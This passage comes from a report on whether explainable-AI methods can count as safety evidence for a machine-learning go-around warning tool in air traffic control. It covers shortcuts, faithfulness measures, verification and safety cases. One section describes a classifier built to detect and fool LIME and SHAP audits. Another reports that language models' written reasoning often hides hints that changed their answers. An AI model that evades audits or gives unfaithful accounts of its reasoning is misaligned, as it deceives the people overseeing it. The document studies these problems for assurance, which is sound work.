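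Their explanations of single flights have a different gap. They multiply each input's overall importance by how unusual its value is, and they decide in advance which direction of deviation counts towards a go-around. An unusually strong tailwind always counts towards one, so the explanation would not reveal it if the model had learned the opposite.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In the readable formula from the previous section, an approach with an 8-knot tailwind had a probability of 0.33, enough for a warning. At 7.5 knots, with everything else the same, the probability is just under 0.30 and there is no warning. Wind reports normally give whole knots, so this counterfactual is a reason to check the wind data as well as the model. For the neural network, the counterfactual might be a change of runway. Each counterfactual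 covers only one case, and a search for the smallest change can produce conditions that never occur at the airport.

One of EASA's examples, local approximation, uses a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) describes LIME, a local method of this kind, and surrogates that approximate the whole model. If the supplier fitted a small decision tree to the go-around network, the tree might split the approaches first by runway and only then by wind. The safety team would see the dependence on the runway at once. But the tree fits best where there is the most data, so it may miss what the network does on a little-used runway.

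Rules extracted from a network have a similar weakness. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) tested rules from TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a camera image. Each rule is meant to pick out images with a certain feature, and its precision is the share of the images it picks that have that feature. Several rules had 100 per cent precision on test images, but the rule for images without a skid mark had 0 per cent, probably because the test set contained very few such images.

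None of these methods shows why the model came to use an input, because they all leave the training data unchanged. To find out, an engineer can remove some records, retrain the model and compare the predictions, an approach that Cantero and colleagues list as "influential observations". The go-around network is small, so the supplier could easily retrain it without the tailwind approaches to runway 27 and check whether the credit assigned to the runway drops sharply. To find dependencies on upstream data sources, the supplier has to disturb those sources, for example by delaying the wind reading by ten minutes, because an attribution chart for a 10-knot reading is identical whether the reading is fresh or stale.

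### Shortcuts behind good test scores

A shortcut is an unintended cue that a model uses because it correlates with the right answer in the training data. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse relied on subtle facial expressions and failed when it could not see its questioner's face. Shortcuts are hard to detect from test scores because the cue usually works in the test data too.

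*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers that both scored well on a standard set of photographs, by mapping which pixels contributed to each decision. One classifier recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. The other classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that made the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this reliance on padding when they inspected the maps by hand, and found it only after a program had grouped similar maps. A supplier that reads a few dozen explanations of go-around warnings could just as easily miss a shortcut that affects one runway.

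Li and colleagues found that networks for recognising military vehicles in radar images relied on the background. The eight networks they tested had test accuracies of 93 to 98 per cent, yet the background received between 27 and 50 per cent of the Shapley credit. Its share was largest in the network with the highest test accuracy. Relying on the background did not lower test accuracy, because the test images came from similar scenes and each type of vehicle had much the same background as in training. The go-around supplier would face the same problem if it tested the model on a random tenth of its approaches, as Ding and colleagues did with theirs, because the same runways would have had the same winds in both the training and test sets.

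A shortcut can account for a large part of a good score. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model for detecting attacks on computer networks that reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. SHAP showed that the model's most important input was the time of the event. The dataset combined separate recording sessions, one for each type of attack, so the time was enough to identify the attack. Without the timestamp, the score fell to 0.662. The developers added an automatic test that fails if anyone puts the timestamp back.

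*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) reports that the columns that defined the labels, together with copies of those columns, accounted for 99.7 per cent of feature importance in an early version of a water-quality model, so the model was largely reconstructing the labelling rule. A go-around tool would have a similar fault if its inputs included data from after the crew had begun to climb. Ding and colleagues avoided this by removing those data points.

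In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the corners of a runway in pictures from two simulators and two satellite-image sources. They then broke the network's internal signals down into 512 components. A component that was active about equally often in all four sources probably responded to the runway itself, while one that was active mainly in one or two probably responded to the style of the pictures. Style components received about 18 per cent of the reliance score in the network's final step. The abstract describes the other 82 per cent as "almost all" of the weight, which seems overstated for a landing system. The researchers also split the components at the median, so half of them counted as style whatever they responded to.

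*Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026) found that destination and route were more important than weather in predicting one of the numbers that describe an aircraft's climb. The paper attributes this to their effect on how much fuel the aircraft carries, and therefore on its mass, so they seem to be a proxy for mass. This dependence makes physical sense, but it assumes that fuelling practices stay the same. It could fail if an airline began carrying fuel for the return flight because fuel was cheaper at its home airport.

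Explanations can also provide evidence that a model relies on sensible features. *VeriX* (2022) trained a network on the TaxiNet images and found that it mainly used the centre line, which is reasonable for measuring an aircraft's distance from that line. These aviation examples all come from research models, so they do not show how often products in service contain shortcuts.

### From a finding to a hazard record

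The supplier extends its calculation to several thousand approaches and finds that the runway identifier receives 45 per cent of the credit on average. To decide whether this is a hazard, the tower's safety team first compares the finding with the documented operational design domain (ODD). The ODD allows tailwinds in all four landing directions and sets no condition on how the airport allocates its runways, but 90 per cent of the tailwind approaches in the training records went to runway 27. The model may therefore depend on a condition that the ODD does not contain. This comparison requires a detailed ODD, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that studies of vision-based landing rarely publish one.

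The team then asks controllers and pilots whether the dependence makes sense. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) points out that it often takes expert knowledge to tell a shortcut from a harmless feature. At JFK, it would be reasonable for a model to use the runway, since Ding and colleagues counted 1.11 go-arounds per 100 arrivals on runway 04L and 0.19 on runway 31R. As possible reasons, they suggest that airports may turn to little-used runways in bad weather, that departures usually share these runways, and that pilots may have less experience of them. If the tower's controllers explain that noise rules keep arrivals on runway 27 even in a tailwind, and they know of no other reason why its approaches should be riskier, the runway is more likely to be a proxy.

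The supplier tests the idea by altering the input. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports such a test on an early version of Boeing's TaxiNet. A Berkeley team varied the scene in a flight simulator, at first without knowing which images Boeing had trained it on, so that this knowledge could not influence where they looked for failures. A tyre mark on the runway, for instance, had a negligible effect.

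The supplier of the go-around tool changes only the runway identifier, from 27 to 18, in the records of tailwind approaches to runway 27. The tool warns of 80 per cent of the go-arounds with the original identifier but 30 per cent with the new one, so the model depends on the identifier. The test is weaker evidence that the tool would catch only 30 per cent on the real runway 18, because aircraft may fly that approach differently and the records contain too few tailwind approaches there to check.

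The team can now describe the effect on the whole system. If the airport closes runway 27 and moves its arrivals to runway 18, the tool will miss most go-arounds in a tailwind. The hazard is missing warnings on runway 18. The consequence, as with any go-around the tool misses, is a loss of separation from a departing aircraft. The team has already rated this consequence as major.

The likelihood estimate is for a hypothetical three-month closure of runway 27. The tower would handle 25,000 approaches, 5,000 of them in a tailwind above 5 knots, and 1 per cent of those 5,000, or 50, would end in a go-around. In the tower's four years of records, six of the 300 go-arounds in such tailwinds led to lost separation, or one in 50. The team assumes that controllers hold the departure whenever they see a warning. If the tool misses 20 per cent of the go-arounds, 10 come without a warning and the expected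 number of losses of separation is 0.2, or 0.8 per 100,000 approaches. If it misses 70 per cent, 35 come without a warning and the expected number is 0.7, or 2.8 per 100,000. The tower's target is below one per 100,000, so the risk is unacceptable unless the tool works about as well on runway 18 as on runway 27. The true rate could be higher, because controllers may release more departures once they rely on the tool.

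The team next looks for a control. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) suggests removing a shortcut from the input or collecting new data. Removing the runway identifier would be easy, but the model would lose any legitimate information it carries. The supplier could give the model some of that information directly. Ding and colleagues, for example, use separate inputs for whether departures share the landing runway and whether it crosses another runway in use. Even then, the model might find another shortcut. When Li and colleagues evened out the brightness of the background in their images, the credit assigned to the background fell, but the larger networks still used its texture. The other option, collecting data on enough tailwind approaches to runway 18, could take years.

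Another possible control is a run-time guard, which catches doubtful inputs while the system is operating. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) built one for TaxiNet from rules that describe the network's internal signals when its output is wrong. The tower could use a much simpler guard that displays "no prediction" in a tailwind on runway 18, so that the controller does not mistake a gap in the model for a safe approach.

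The team chooses this display and has the supplier retrain the model with more weight on tailwind approaches on the other runways. Until the new model is proven, the tower keeps its old rule of holding departures in a tailwind on every runway except 27.

Finally, the record needs a requirement that the supplier can measure. For each approach, the supplier divides the absolute value of the runway identifier's credit by the sum of the absolute values of all the credits. The team requires this share to average no more than 20 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent that each of the four inputs would get from an equal division. The record also has to specify the attribution method, the baseline and a fixed set of approaches, or the supplier could meet the limit by changing one of them. The team applies the limit to each landing direction separately, so that little-used runways count too. Auditors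 can repeat the measurement later.

The 20 per cent figure is still a judgement, and meeting it does not show that the tool works. Valentin and colleagues trained two versions of their landing network. The style components had shares of 18 and 20 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful, but the networks' typical errors were 1.9 and 3.2 pixels. *AquaSense-ICS* warns that SHAP divides credit among correlated inputs, so the runway's share could fall because another input had taken over part of its role. The credits may also not match what the network computes.

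The team therefore also requires the tool to warn of at least 80 per cent of the go-arounds when the supplier repeats the test with the altered identifier. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, also concerned behaviour. If the tower could have only one of its two requirements, it should keep the one about warnings, because missed warnings are what endanger aircraft. The limit on the runway's share is useful because it can reveal a growing dependence before the tool misses any go-around.

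### Where the record enters the safety analysis

In a functional hazard assessment (FHA), which is part of a system safety assessment, analysts list and classify the failures of each function. ARP4761A is the industry standard for the safety assessment of aircraft systems. Analysts usually begin the FHA before there is a detailed design, so they could not have listed a dependence on the runway identifier. They would already have an entry for "no warning before a go-around", but without the finding they might assume that missed warnings occur at random, a few on each runway. Because of the finding, they need another entry for the loss of most tailwind warnings on one runway for as long as another is closed. A single missed warning is as severe as before, but the supplier's average miss rate no longer gives its likelihood.

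The finding fits better into systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, even when no component has failed. This suits the go-around tool, which would be computing exactly what its weights specify. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, find the scenarios that could lead to them, and derive safety requirements.

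In the tower's control structure, the controller gives take-off clearances based partly on the tool's warnings. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways a control action can be unsafe: it is not given when needed, given when it creates a hazard, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. At the tower, the unsafe action is giving a take-off clearance when an arriving aircraft is about to go around.

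The analysts then ask why a controller would do this, and they can use the model's explanation to find out. The controller expects the aircraft to land because there is no warning. There is no warning because the model treats approaches to runway 18 as low-risk, since most of the tailwind approaches in its training data went to runway 27. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that such a scenario may lead analysts to revise a controller or add one, and that they then repeat the analysis with the new control structure. At the tower, they would have to examine the "no prediction" display this way, since controllers might start to ignore it during a long closure. The same paper warns that STPA is labour-intensive and needs experts. A small tower might therefore use it only for findings that it cannot resolve by a simple change to the model.

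Many analysts would stop at the missing warning without examining the training data. Of the 31 studies of STPA for learning systems that Qi and colleagues reviewed, only two modelled development as well as operation. They argue that operational failures alone cannot fully reveal causes in data collection, training or model structure. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the stages of development and models the layers inside a network. They demonstrated it on emergency braking for cars, but the same reasoning applies to the tower. The supplier's selection of training records becomes a control action, which is unsafe if it includes too few tailwind approaches to runway 18. The resulting safety requirement applies to the people who choose the data, and they can meet it before the tool reaches a controller's display.

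## Whether explanations can count as safety evidence

In the previous section, an attribution chart led the tower's safety team to a hazard, and a test with altered runway identifiers confirmed it. The chart did not have to be exact, because the team checked the suspicion in another way. The supplier would need much more from a chart if it showed the tower that the runway identifier received little credit and concluded that the hazard was absent. That argument has four premises. The explanation is faithful to the model, its reader interprets it correctly, the explained cases cover the operational design domain (ODD), and what the explanation reveals bears on a hazard. If any premise fails, the conclusion does not follow. A team that is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, sure of all four. (All figures for the tower and its tool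 are again illustrative.)

### Whether the explanation matches the model

Fidelity, which most researchers call faithfulness, is hard to measure because nobody knows the true reasons for the network's outputs. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without this knowledge, most metrics give only a rough comparison of explanation methods. Early studies therefore looked for explanations that were clearly wrong.

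Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for maps that highlight the important parts of an image. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

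Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomised, so an engineer judging them by eye could easily have accepted them, even though the signs of the credits no longer matched the originals.

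The tower's supplier could run the first test in minutes by replacing the network's 1,345 numbers and redrawing its chart. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. A pass is also weak evidence, since a chart can change with the weights and still be wrong.

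Explanation methods often give different answers, which limits the confidence a supplier can gain by using several of them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often encountered such disagreements. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. In an online study of how practitioners resolve disagreements, 86 per cent of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way of deciding.

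Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. One example is the readable formula from earlier, applied to an approach with a 2-knot tailwind, a speed of 160 knots and a height of 320 feet above the standard path. A gradient method measures the effect of one more unit of each input, which is 0.3 for tailwind, 0.09 for speed and 0.005 for height, so tailwind ranks first. A method that measures each input's whole contribution gives 0.6 for tailwind, 1.8 for speed and 1.6 for height, so tailwind ranks last. Both rankings are correct, which becomes a problem if the supplier can choose whichever chart suits it.

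*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would give the tower more consistent reports, but two methods can agree and still make the same error. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer can deceive these methods on purpose. LIME and SHAP both work by feeding artificial variations of a case to the model. The researchers built a classifier e that detects such variations:

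e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

The classifier decided real cases on race alone but relied on an irrelevant input for artificial ones. With data on US defendants' predicted risk of reoffending, LIME ranked the irrelevant input first for every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still ranked something other than race first in 84 per cent of cases.

An aviation authority can detect a switch between two models by demanding the code, which an outside critic of a commercial product may be unable to do. But even an honest supplier's explanations can have a milder form of the same problem. To calculate the runway identifier's credit, SHAP may combine strong tailwinds with runways that hardly ever have them. Training did little to constrain the network's outputs for such combinations, so the credits partly reflect behaviour that may never occur in service.

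Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models such as neural networks, the credits some methods assign to inputs may be no better than random guessing for working out how the output changes when one input changes. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the baseline. Linearity means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's credit depends only on its own effect.

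Suppose only the tailwind varies. The predicted probability of a go-around averages 0.05 over the usual winds and is 0.25 at 10 knots. Completeness then fixes the tailwind's credit at 0.20, the difference between the two. Two models could have this same credit at 10 knots even if one predicts 0.30 at 11 knots and the other predicts 0.20. In the second model, increasing the tailwind from 10 to 11 knots makes a go-around less likely, but the chart does not show this.

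The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were still close to guessing when used to tell whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method tested was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For the tower, this means raising the tailwind by a knot and reading the new probability.

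### Measures of fidelity and their disagreements

More recent work examines the measures of faithfulness themselves. Two common ones are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much of the output is lost when the model gets only the inputs named in the explanation, and comprehensiveness is how much is lost when those inputs are removed. A faithful explanation should score low on sufficiency and high on comprehensiveness.

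The two can conflict. Imagine an approach with a predicted risk of 0.30 and a fixed height. With only the tailwind known, the prediction is 0.20. The runway gives the same 0.20 and adds nothing to the tailwind, because the two carry the same information. With only the speed known, the prediction is 0.05, but speed together with either of the others gives the full 0.30. One explanation names the tailwind as the main reason and another names the speed:

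| Named reason | Lost if only this input remains (lower is better) | Lost if this input is removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |
| Speed | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |

The tailwind explanation is more faithful by sufficiency, and the speed explanation by comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the credits predict and the change that actually occurs. The researchers do not reject fidelity, but argue that it leaves several choices open, including which changes to the input to test and how to combine the results. They say an auditor has to justify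 these choices by how the explanation will be used.

Tower staff can justify their choices fairly easily. They are worried about a runway closure, so the relevant change is switching to a different runway identifier in a tailwind, and the relevant result is whether a warning disappears. Removing the runway identifier altogether would not represent anything that happens in service.

Other recent results also count against relying on a single fidelity score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when researchers rank attribution methods by deleting or inserting inputs, the ranking depends heavily on the value they substitute for a missing input. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, found two faithfulness metrics that did not correlate with any of the others. A supplier could also choose a test that its method cannot fail. *Local Additive Feature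 Attribution* (2026) points out that any complete method trivially passes a check that the credits add up to the right total. The fact that SHAP passes this check therefore gives the tower no information about this particular model.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the credits SHAP assigned to 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The size of the credits had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. The paper calls this correlation moderate, but it seems weaker than that. The credits did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

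Retraining causes a further difficulty because it can change how an explanation ranks a model's inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order). Suppose two equally good training runs produce one model that relies more on the tailwind and another that relies more on the runway. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had rankings that changed with the random start of training. This preprint by independent researchers misstates the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, so readers should treat its account of other work with caution, but the mistake doesn't affect the proof outlined here.

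This instability does not make a frozen model's chart false, since the chart describes only that model. It matters when the supplier retrains the model and reports that the runway identifier's share has fallen from 45 to 17 per cent. The supplier should repeat the training from several random starts to measure how much the share varies by chance.

Nobody can certify an attribution method as faithful in general, but a supplier can check a method on models whose workings it knows. *XAI-Units* proposes unit tests for this purpose. The tower's supplier could apply its method to the readable formula and see whether the method recovers the known weights. The supplier can also test each specific conclusion directly on the network, which is usually the better use of its time for a model with four readings.

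### The stated reasoning of language models

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a ready-made explanation. If the supplier built a later version of the tool on such a model, the controller might read that the aircraft is high and fast in a tailwind. Researchers usually test whether such text is faithful by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

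Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites earlier results of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an investigator who had only the answers would miss most of them. Young notes that the rates also depend on how responses are classified, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

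*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a deception. But if the runway identifier influenced a warning, a safety team needs to know, even if everything the text does describe is correct. Models also differ too much for the tower to rely on a rate measured on another model. A supplier that wants to use stated reasoning as evidence would have to change the runway identifier in its own system and count how often the text mentions it.

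### Whether readers interpret it correctly

A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who does not know what the numbers mean. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The readable formula shows why this inference can fail. If the average tailwind is 3 knots, the tailwind gets zero credit on an approach with a 3-knot tailwind. Yet each additional knot would add 0.3 to z, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude from the zero credit that the model does not use the tailwind.

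Expertise may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. *Explainable AI* acknowledges that an explanation can be mathematically faithful without matching the concepts experts use, in which case regulators and engineers cannot rely on it for decisions.

The supplier can measure how often analysts misread explanations, though critics sometimes treat misreading as a reason to give up on them. Suppose the supplier prepares ten networks, makes five of them depend on the runway identifier, and asks the analysts to find those five from the charts alone. If they find four, their detection rate is 80 per cent, though five networks are too few for a precise figure. The team should also write down in advance which result would count as a problem, so that nobody can reinterpret an awkward chart afterwards. These measures suit analysts but not controllers, who may rely too much on a tool that provides explanations.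 The later section on explanations shown to pilots and controllers discusses that problem.

### How many explained cases are enough

Suppose a fault affects a fraction q of approaches, and the supplier draws n approaches independently and at random from those the tool will meet. The probability that none of them has the fault is (1 − q)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the fault affects less than a fraction q of approaches, the supplier needs a sample without faults that is large enough to make this probability 0.05 or less:

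(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For q = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the supplier needs 299 clean cases. When q is small, the number needed is close to 3/q. A bound of one in ten million therefore requires about 30 million clean cases, or 300 years of traffic at a tower that handles 100,000 approaches a year. A computer could produce that many explanations for a simulated airport, but people could not read them all, and a program that screened them would find only the faults it had been written to look for.

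The calculation also assumes that the analysts always notice the fault. If they notice it in 80 per cent of the affected cases, 0.8q replaces q and the number of cases the supplier needs rises from 299 to 373. Doubts about the explanations' fidelity or the analysts' reliability therefore increase the number of cases needed.

A random sample may also miss the conditions that matter. If one runway takes 2 per cent of arrivals, about six of the 299 approaches will be to that runway. Finding no fault in those six only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fault affects less than 39 per cent of approaches there. The supplier should draw a separate sample of tailwind approaches for each runway, but the records contain too few for runway 18.

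The bound applies equally to ordinary tests. However, a test result concerns a single case, whereas an explanation may reveal a rule that also covers untested cases. The readable formula does this, because an engineer who has read the weight for tailwind knows its effect on every approach. A SHAP chart for a network gives no such guarantee about the next approach. Explanations are much better evidence when the supplier is looking for a fault. If a fault affects 1 per cent of approaches, a sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, and one convincing case is enough to start an investigation.

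### Whether the finding bears on a hazard

The tower's goal is to prevent losses of separation, which a chart of credits does not measure. A sceptic can go further and argue that explanations are redundant. The team turned its finding into a requirement to warn of at least 80 per cent of go-arounds after a change of identifier. On the sceptic's view, the test of that requirement then provided all the evidence, and the supplier could have run it without any chart.

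The effect of closing Runway 27 could have been tested without the chart, but there would have been no reason to do so. The runway had never closed during the recorded period, so the ordinary test data could not show what a closure would do. The chart's contribution is easy to undervalue afterwards because the finished safety argument refers mainly to the test.

*Explainable AI* claims a larger role for explanation, particularly for rare and dangerous events that hardly appear in the data. It proposes three pillars for certification. Engineers would compare explanations with known physics, observe how explanations change as conditions move away from the training data, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. For the go-around tool, they might make the comparison with physics by checking that more tailwind never lowers the predicted risk when everything else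 stays the same. That check is clearly relevant to the hazard, and a developer may not think of it until someone asks what the model should have learned. The paper also concedes that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation themselves.

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, call explanation the foundation of every part of responsible AI, including safety. That seems too strong, since a supplier can also establish a model's safety-relevant properties by proof.

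### Proof and run-time safeguards

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, the tower might require a warning on all four runways whenever the tailwind is 10 to 15 knots, the speed is 160 to 170 knots, and the height is 400 to 500 feet above the standard path. With a warning threshold of 0.30, the network's equations require w·h₂ + b to be at least ln(0.30/0.70), or about −0.85.

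A verifier looks for an input in the range that breaks this rule. This is possible because each of the network's 64 units computes max(0, something), so each is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that is a plain sum. For example, if the tailwind t is between 10 and 15 knots, a unit that computes max(0, 0.2t − 1) has an output between 1 and 2, so the verifier can treat it as always on. If a unit could be on or off, the verifier checks both. In principle there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, but bounds like this one can eliminate large numbers of them at once. The verifier eventually finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists. Unlike the earlier search over 160,064 combinations, the proof also covers every value between the steps.

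For a property that engineers can write down, a proof is far stronger evidence than an explanation. Engineers can easily specify a range of tailwinds, but nobody can define "every image that contains a runway" as a range of pixel values. A proof about the network also doesn't show that the wind reading is correct, or that the approaches in question tend to end in go-arounds. *VeriX*, the method tested on the TaxiNet images, combines proof and explanation by using a solver to prove that limited changes to the pixels outside its explanation leave the network's output essentially unchanged.

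Run-time safeguards are useful when designers cannot verify enough in advance. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reports the view that full verification at design time is intractable for complex, highly automated systems, which therefore need some verification during operation. How to provide the oracle, the part of the monitor that decides whether an output is right, remains unsolved. At the tower, the outcome becomes known about 100 seconds after the prediction, too late for the controller's decision. The "no prediction" display on runway 18 avoids this problem by checking the inputs instead of the output. The display works without any explanation, but the team needed the attribution chart to know where to use it.

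Chance and colleagues also describe corroborative verification, in which engineers gain confidence when different kinds of evidence agree. Explanations fit this method well, as long as the different kinds of evidence do not share a weakness. For example, a SHAP chart and a test based on the same unrepresentative records may agree because both miss the same landing approaches.

### The case for interpretable models

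The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. According to Slack and colleagues, she objects that explanations produced after training are not necessarily faithful to the model and present correlations instead of the original computation. An interpretable model removes the question of fidelity, but the other three premises still have to hold. Tower staff can misread a formula, fit it to unrepresentative data, or learn something from it that has no bearing on safety.

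The usual objection to simple models is that they perform worse. Baker and Xiang note that linear models cannot represent complicated relationships and that more advanced models often outperform logistic regression. They also note that even simple models become harder to follow as the number of inputs grows. Generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input, are a compromise. They can represent a risk that rises slowly up to 8 knots of tailwind and steeply after that, and an engineer can still read each curve.

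The tower can estimate how using a readable formula instead of the network would affect safety. Suppose a formula with a separate tailwind weight for each runway catches 81 per cent of go-arounds and the network catches 84 per cent, with the same number of false warnings. The tower has about 300 go-arounds a year, so the formula would miss nine more. In the tower's records, one go-around in 150 led to a loss of separation, so nine more missed go-arounds would mean about 0.06 more losses a year, compared with the target of fewer than one. With the formula, the safety team could read every weight and would not need a separate explanation method. For a tool with four meaningful inputs, the supplier should have to justify using the network. Rudin's case is weaker for a system that locates a runway in camera images, because no readable formula over pixels is likely to perform well enough.

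### A sample claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses that a safety case must show how each piece of evidence supports the claim, not just collect documents. The argument can therefore include an explanation without treating it as proof.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such a case for a learned component. Its six stages run from scoping and safety requirements through data, model learning and verification to deployment. According to Chance and colleagues, developers carry out the assurance work alongside development and return to earlier stages when they learn something new. They add that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. The tower's requirement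 to warn of 80 per cent of go-arounds after a change of runway identifier is a requirement of this kind. Because the 20 per cent limit on the identifier's share of the credit concerns neither performance nor robustness, it belongs in the argument as supporting evidence.

Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli of the University of York, where AMLAS originated, studied a system that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation and included explanations of its model in a safety argument. They concluded that explanation methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. Ward and Habli have published a template for arguing that a model is interpretable enough, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites. *E-LENS* (2025) describes similar reusable patterns for several phases of machine learning, from requirements to deployment.

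At the tower, the supplier has retrained the model and wants to end the old rule of holding departures in a tailwind on runways other than 27. The request excludes runway 18 because the tool still displays "no prediction" there. The supplier kept 100,000 of the recorded approaches out of training, including 68 go-arounds in a tailwind on runway 27 that it uses for the test with altered identifiers.

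| Part of the argument | Content (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a tailwind above 5 knots, the tool warns of at least 80 per cent of go-arounds on each runway where it displays a prediction |
| Evidence from testing | With the identifier changed to each of the other two runways, the tool still warns of 56 of the 68 go-arounds, or 82 per cent |
| Evidence from explanation | The runway identifier's average share of the credit has fallen from 45 to 17 per cent, below the limit of 20 |
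| Counter-evidence | The share ranged from 12 to 24 per cent when the supplier trained the model from five random starts |
| Counter-evidence | With only 68 cases, the true warning rate could be as low as about 73 per cent (95 per cent confidence) |

The explanation supports the claim only weakly. The new share is well below 45 per cent in every training run, so the model probably depends less on the identifier than before. However, the share may be above or below 20 per cent by chance, and neither figure is a warning rate.

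The small number of cases is a more serious problem. In the earlier calculation for a runway closure, a tool that missed 20 per cent of go-arounds led to an expected 0.8 losses of separation per 100,000 approaches. If it missed 27 per cent, the figure would be about 1.1, just above the target. The team therefore keeps the holding rule on these runways and continues to use the tool on runway 27.

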